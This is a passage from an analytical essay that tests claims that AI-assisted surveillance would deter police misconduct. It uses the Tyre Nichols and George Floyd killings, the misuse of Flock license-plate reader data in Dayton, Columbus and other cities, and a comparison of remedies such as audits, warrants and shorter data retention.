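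Diamandis published his essay less than three months after Planet's announcement but did not mention it. He quoted Marshall's assurance that accountability would be there "for the whole world to see, no matter what", and wrote that governments own the map but "Planet owns the sky above the map". Yet a government had asked Planet to stop showing the public a war that the government was fighting, and Planet had agreed. The satellites could still take the pictures, so more satellites would not have kept the images public.

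### Two deaths on camera

Ellison said his system would have prevented the death of Tyre Nichols, who was 29. On the evening of 7 January 2023, Memphis police officers pulled Nichols from his car and used pepper spray and a Taser on him, and he ran. Officers caught him about eight minutes later near his mother's house and punched him, kicked him and hit him with a baton for about three minutes. He died three days later.

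The city released four videos, three from officers' body cameras and one from a police camera on a pole. The pole camera recorded no sound but had the clearest view of the beating. The officers wearing body cameras knew they had them on. They shouted at Nichols to give them his hands while other officers were holding his arms, and afterward they said he had reached for a gun. They may have said some of this because they were being recorded. It is less clear whether they had noticed the pole camera.

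So the cameras did not deter these officers. Ellison could reply that the officers did not expect anyone to look at the footage in time, and that AI would change this. Memphis police could already view their pole cameras live from a control room, but nobody there stopped the beating.

An alert when the beating began would have given a supervisor about three minutes to look at the video, decide that the force was unlawful and order the officers to stop. An alert when the officers first used the pepper spray and the Taser would have come about eight minutes before the beating started, and a supervisor might have used that time to take charge of the chase. Ellison's system could therefore have saved Nichols, but only if the software flagged a use of force that many departments treat as routine and a supervisor thought it worth interrupting.

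A 911 dispatcher, Jena Scurry, was watching live on a street camera when Derek Chauvin murdered George Floyd in Minneapolis in May 2020. She testified at Chauvin's trial that she saw officers holding Floyd down, and that the picture changed so little she wondered whether the screen had frozen. She called a police sergeant, telling him he could call her a snitch if he liked, and he said he would find out what was going on. By the time he spoke to Chauvin, an ambulance had taken Floyd away.

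This is close to the arrangement Ellison described, with a person in place of the software. Chauvin knelt on Floyd for about nine and a half minutes, three times as long as the beating in Memphis. Scurry noticed that something was wrong and told someone with authority over the officers, but Floyd still died. This case disproves Ellison's statement that such a death "can't happen" if headquarters can see it, though it doesn't show how often live alerts would succeed. Scurry had other calls to handle, and software might have raised the alarm several minutes earlier.

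Recordings did more good after the deaths of Nichols and Floyd than during them. The first Memphis police report portrayed Nichols as the aggressor, but the city's videos contradicted it. Minneapolis police first announced that a man had died after a "medical incident", but a teenager's phone video showed what had happened to Floyd. Police body cameras also recorded his death, but the public did not see that footage for weeks. Bystanders' phones, which needed neither AI nor a trillion sensors, are probably the best example of the two-way watching that Diamandis wants.

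Video did not guarantee punishment, however. Two of the five Memphis officers charged pleaded guilty in federal court. In 2024 a federal jury convicted the other three of witness tampering, and one of them also of a civil-rights offense, but a judge later ordered a new trial. In 2025 a state jury saw the videos and acquitted the same three of murder. An officer who followed these cases could reasonably conclude that even a clear recording of a fatal beating may not lead to a conviction.

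### Dayton's license-plate readers

Police departments that use Flock Safety's license-plate readers can share their records, so an officer in one town may be able to trace a car across much of the country. The system also logs each search and the reason the officer typed in, so it offers a test of whether police behave better when a computer records what they do.

Dayton, Ohio, had better rules than most cities. A 2021 ordinance required a public hearing, a usage policy and an impact report before police could acquire new surveillance technology. The city commission approved the plate readers 3–2 in July 2022, with conditions that included a ban on using the data for immigration enforcement. At the hearing, residents warned that the safeguards were inadequate.

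On 1 May 2026, Dayton's police chief, Kamran Afzal, announced that outside agencies had made 7,100 requests to search the city's license plate reader data in which they cited immigration-related purposes, according to WOSU's *Dayton suspends automated license plate readers after 'egregious' data sharing violations* (2026). The commander responsible had never put the required restrictions in place. Afzal called it "user error" and said there was no sign that Dayton's own officers had misused the data. He could not say whether any agency had acted on what it found.

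Immigration enforcement is lawful, and some residents may have welcomed it. But the city had promised that its cameras would not be used for it. Nobody noticed that the promise was not being kept until a new major took over the program in October 2025 and saw how widely the department was sharing its data. The department stopped sharing data outside Ohio that November. In January, when residents objected to a plan for 27 more cameras, police officials told them that the contract with Flock prohibited immigration searches.

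Shenise Turner-Sloss and Darryl Fairchild, two officials who had voted against the cameras in 2022, demanded the release of all the audit logs, according to WOSU (2026). City workers covered dozens of cameras with black trash bags, and Fortune (2026) reported that Dayton had set aside $30,000 for an audit. In November the city was still trying to find out who had known what and when, and had hired an outside law firm to investigate, according to WHIO's *Dayton hires outside law firm to investigate Flock camera misuse* (2026).

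### What the search logs revealed

Other cities then checked their own logs. In July 2026, at the request of a city council member, police in Columbus, Ohio, published an audit that found up to 15,577 searches of their network possibly related to immigration. According to WVXU's *Columbus police says it will stop using Flock technology if asked* (2026), the audit covered almost 20 million searches, and Columbus officers made only one of the flagged searches. The mayor promptly ended data sharing with the rest of the state (WYSO, 2026).

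About one in 1,300 searches was therefore flagged, which supports the police argument that most use of the system is unobjectionable. But the audit was best at finding searches in which officers had stated the forbidden purpose. These officers probably saw nothing wrong with what they were doing, and may not have known Columbus's rules. An officer who knows a search is improper will type a different reason. As more cities punish searches marked "immigration", fewer officers are likely to write the word, whether or not they stop making such searches.

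Officers who track former partners have a motive to lie. The police chief of Sedgwick, Kansas, used Flock's cameras more than 200 times to follow a former girlfriend and her new boyfriend. His case is a problem for Ellison's argument, because in a small department the chief would receive the AI's alerts. In Reynoldsburg, a suburb of Columbus, two former officers may have made as many as 100 personal searches (Vugrincic, 2026, *Former Reynoldsburg Police officers made dozens of personal searches on surveillance cameras*). The Washington Post found at least 50 cases nationwide in which officers allegedly misused Flock or similar systems, including to stalk women (cited in Landymore, 2026, *Embattled Flock CEO Begs for "Compromise" As Backlash Spills Over*).

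Those 50 officers could be a tiny fraction of those with access, or only the few careless enough to get caught. To find out how common such abuse is, someone would have to check a random sample of searches against the investigations they were supposedly for.

Some audits have been more reassuring. West (2026) reported in *Elgin police chief assures public* that an audit in Elgin, Illinois, found no misuse of its plate readers, which come from a different company. 95.5 WSB reported in *Atlanta police audit finds majority of Flock searches complied with policy* (2026) that most searches in Atlanta followed the rules. Majority compliance is a modest standard, because an officer could follow the rules in most searches and still use others to stalk someone. Atlanta police were investigating the searches the audit flagged and had begun monthly audits.

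The logs are the best evidence in these cases for two-way transparency. A detective who followed a car in 1990 left no automatic record, but one who follows a car through Flock does, and cities learned of much of the misuse from those records. The logs are also evidence that recording people is not enough to improve their conduct. Officers made 7,100 searches that broke Dayton's policy even though the computer recorded each one as it happened. Bentham would have said that the officers had no reason to think anyone was checking.

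### The backlash and the defense

Cities began to drop Flock faster as these stories spread. The Next Web counted at least 80 that had canceled or deactivated Flock's cameras by late June 2026. By the end of August, the anti-surveillance group Secure Justice had counted 214 cities and counties that had dropped Flock since 2021, including 90 in August, according to TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026).

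Ring had already canceled a partnership with Flock in February, after a public outcry over its Super Bowl advertisement for a feature that uses doorbell cameras to find lost dogs. Critics saw the feature as a step toward tracking people. The companies were responding to their customers' anger, not to anything found by an audit or sensor.

Police and Flock argue that cities that drop the company's license plate readers give up a valuable tool for solving crimes. Columbus's deputy police chief, Tim Myers, said his division would stop using Flock if the city asked, but would solve fewer crimes. Flock says its readers help solve hundreds of thousands of crimes a year, and Cleveland's mayor, Justin Bibb, says surveillance technology gives police more data to keep the streets safe. Signal Cleveland pointed out that the city has shared little evidence of how often its police use the readers. Publishing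 those figures could be a first step toward earning public trust. Cleveland also set up an advisory committee on police technology, but quietly dissolved it in 2024 after a couple of private meetings.

In August, Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, apologized for the officers' misuse, and he later called for a national "compromise" between privacy and safety. In the Columbus audit, nearly all the flagged searches came from outside the city's police force, so a city might keep its cameras and stop most of the immigration searches by sharing less data with outside agencies. Sharing less would not stop an officer from searching his own department's records for a former girlfriend.

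### Would the remedies work?

Novak objected in Gizmodo that nothing in the world Diamandis envisions would turn on the cameras in the "smoke-filled back rooms of the powerful", and the Flock cases mostly support that objection. The software recorded the searches, but a new major, a council member, reporters and angry residents had to act on them. In Dayton, even a good law was not enough, because the police did not carry it out.

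Legislators and police departments can choose from several remedies, which would affect the two main kinds of misuse differently.

| Remedy | An officer tracking a former partner | An outside agency making immigration searches |
|---|---|---|
| Regular audits | Likely to catch repeated searches, unlikely to catch one | Catch searches that state the forbidden purpose |
| A warrant for each search of past records | He would have to lie to a judge | A judge would have to approve |
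| Deleting records sooner | Reveals less of her past movements | Little effect on finding where a car is now |
| Ending data sharing | No effect within his own department | Blocks the search |
| Removing the cameras | Blocks the search | Blocks the search |

Audits have the most supporting evidence because they have exposed misuse and led cities to act on it. How well they deter misuse depends on what share of searches auditors check. If an officer makes 50 improper searches and an auditor checks a random 1% of all searches, the chance that the auditor checks at least one of the 50 is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. If the auditor checks 5%, the chance rises to 92%. But the auditor must also recognize the search as improper, which requires comparing it with a real case file.

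An audit's independence also matters. *Rollout of Troy Flock camera audit leads to arguments, accusations* (Ashley, 2026) reports that police in Troy, New York, led an audit that was supposed to settle a dispute over how to regulate the cameras, but officials argued over whether the audit was good enough.

In August 2026 Flock announced that it would require its police customers to use a tool that flags abnormal searches, which WHIO's *Flock updates safeguards after reports of improper use of cameras* (2026) called mandatory audit assistance. This applies Ellison's proposal to the people who run the cameras, with software checking every search rather than a sample. It might work well against an officer who looks up the same plate every night, but it has not yet been independently tested, and somebody in the department still has to act on the alerts. Its effect will also be hard to measure,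 because a better audit will find more misuse at first even if officers are behaving better.

Flock also cut the default period for keeping records from 30 days to seven. An officer could then see only a week of somebody's past movements at once, but could search again each week. New Hampshire law is much stricter. Police there must delete a plate record within three minutes unless it leads to an arrest or citation or matches a vehicle they are looking for. They can still learn that a stolen car has just passed, but they cannot later trace where everyone else has been. They also cannot identify a car that nobody suspected until the next day, which is one of the main uses detectives value. The American Civil Liberties Union called Flock's August changes a step in the right direction but mostly a repeat of earlier measures.

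A warrant requirement would make officers get approval from somebody outside the police before a search, whereas an audit comes afterward. It would slow urgent searches, such as those for a kidnapped child, unless the law made an exception for emergencies, which officers could abuse. *The Law Can't Keep Up with Flock's AI Surveillance* (2026), a commentary by Matthew Cavedon and Laura Bondank-Harmon of the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that the law has fallen behind a system that can now track dissenters. None of the cities in these cases has tested a warrant rule, so its effect on misuse is unknown.

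Removing the cameras is the only remedy certain to prevent their misuse, but it also ends their legitimate uses. Canceling a contract does not always get them removed. *Flock Won't Take No For An Answer* (Hughes, 2026) reported that some cameras stayed in service after communities had canceled, and that police departments had resorted to unplugging or removing them when Flock ignored requests to take them down. In Dayton, any resident could check that trash bags covered the cameras.
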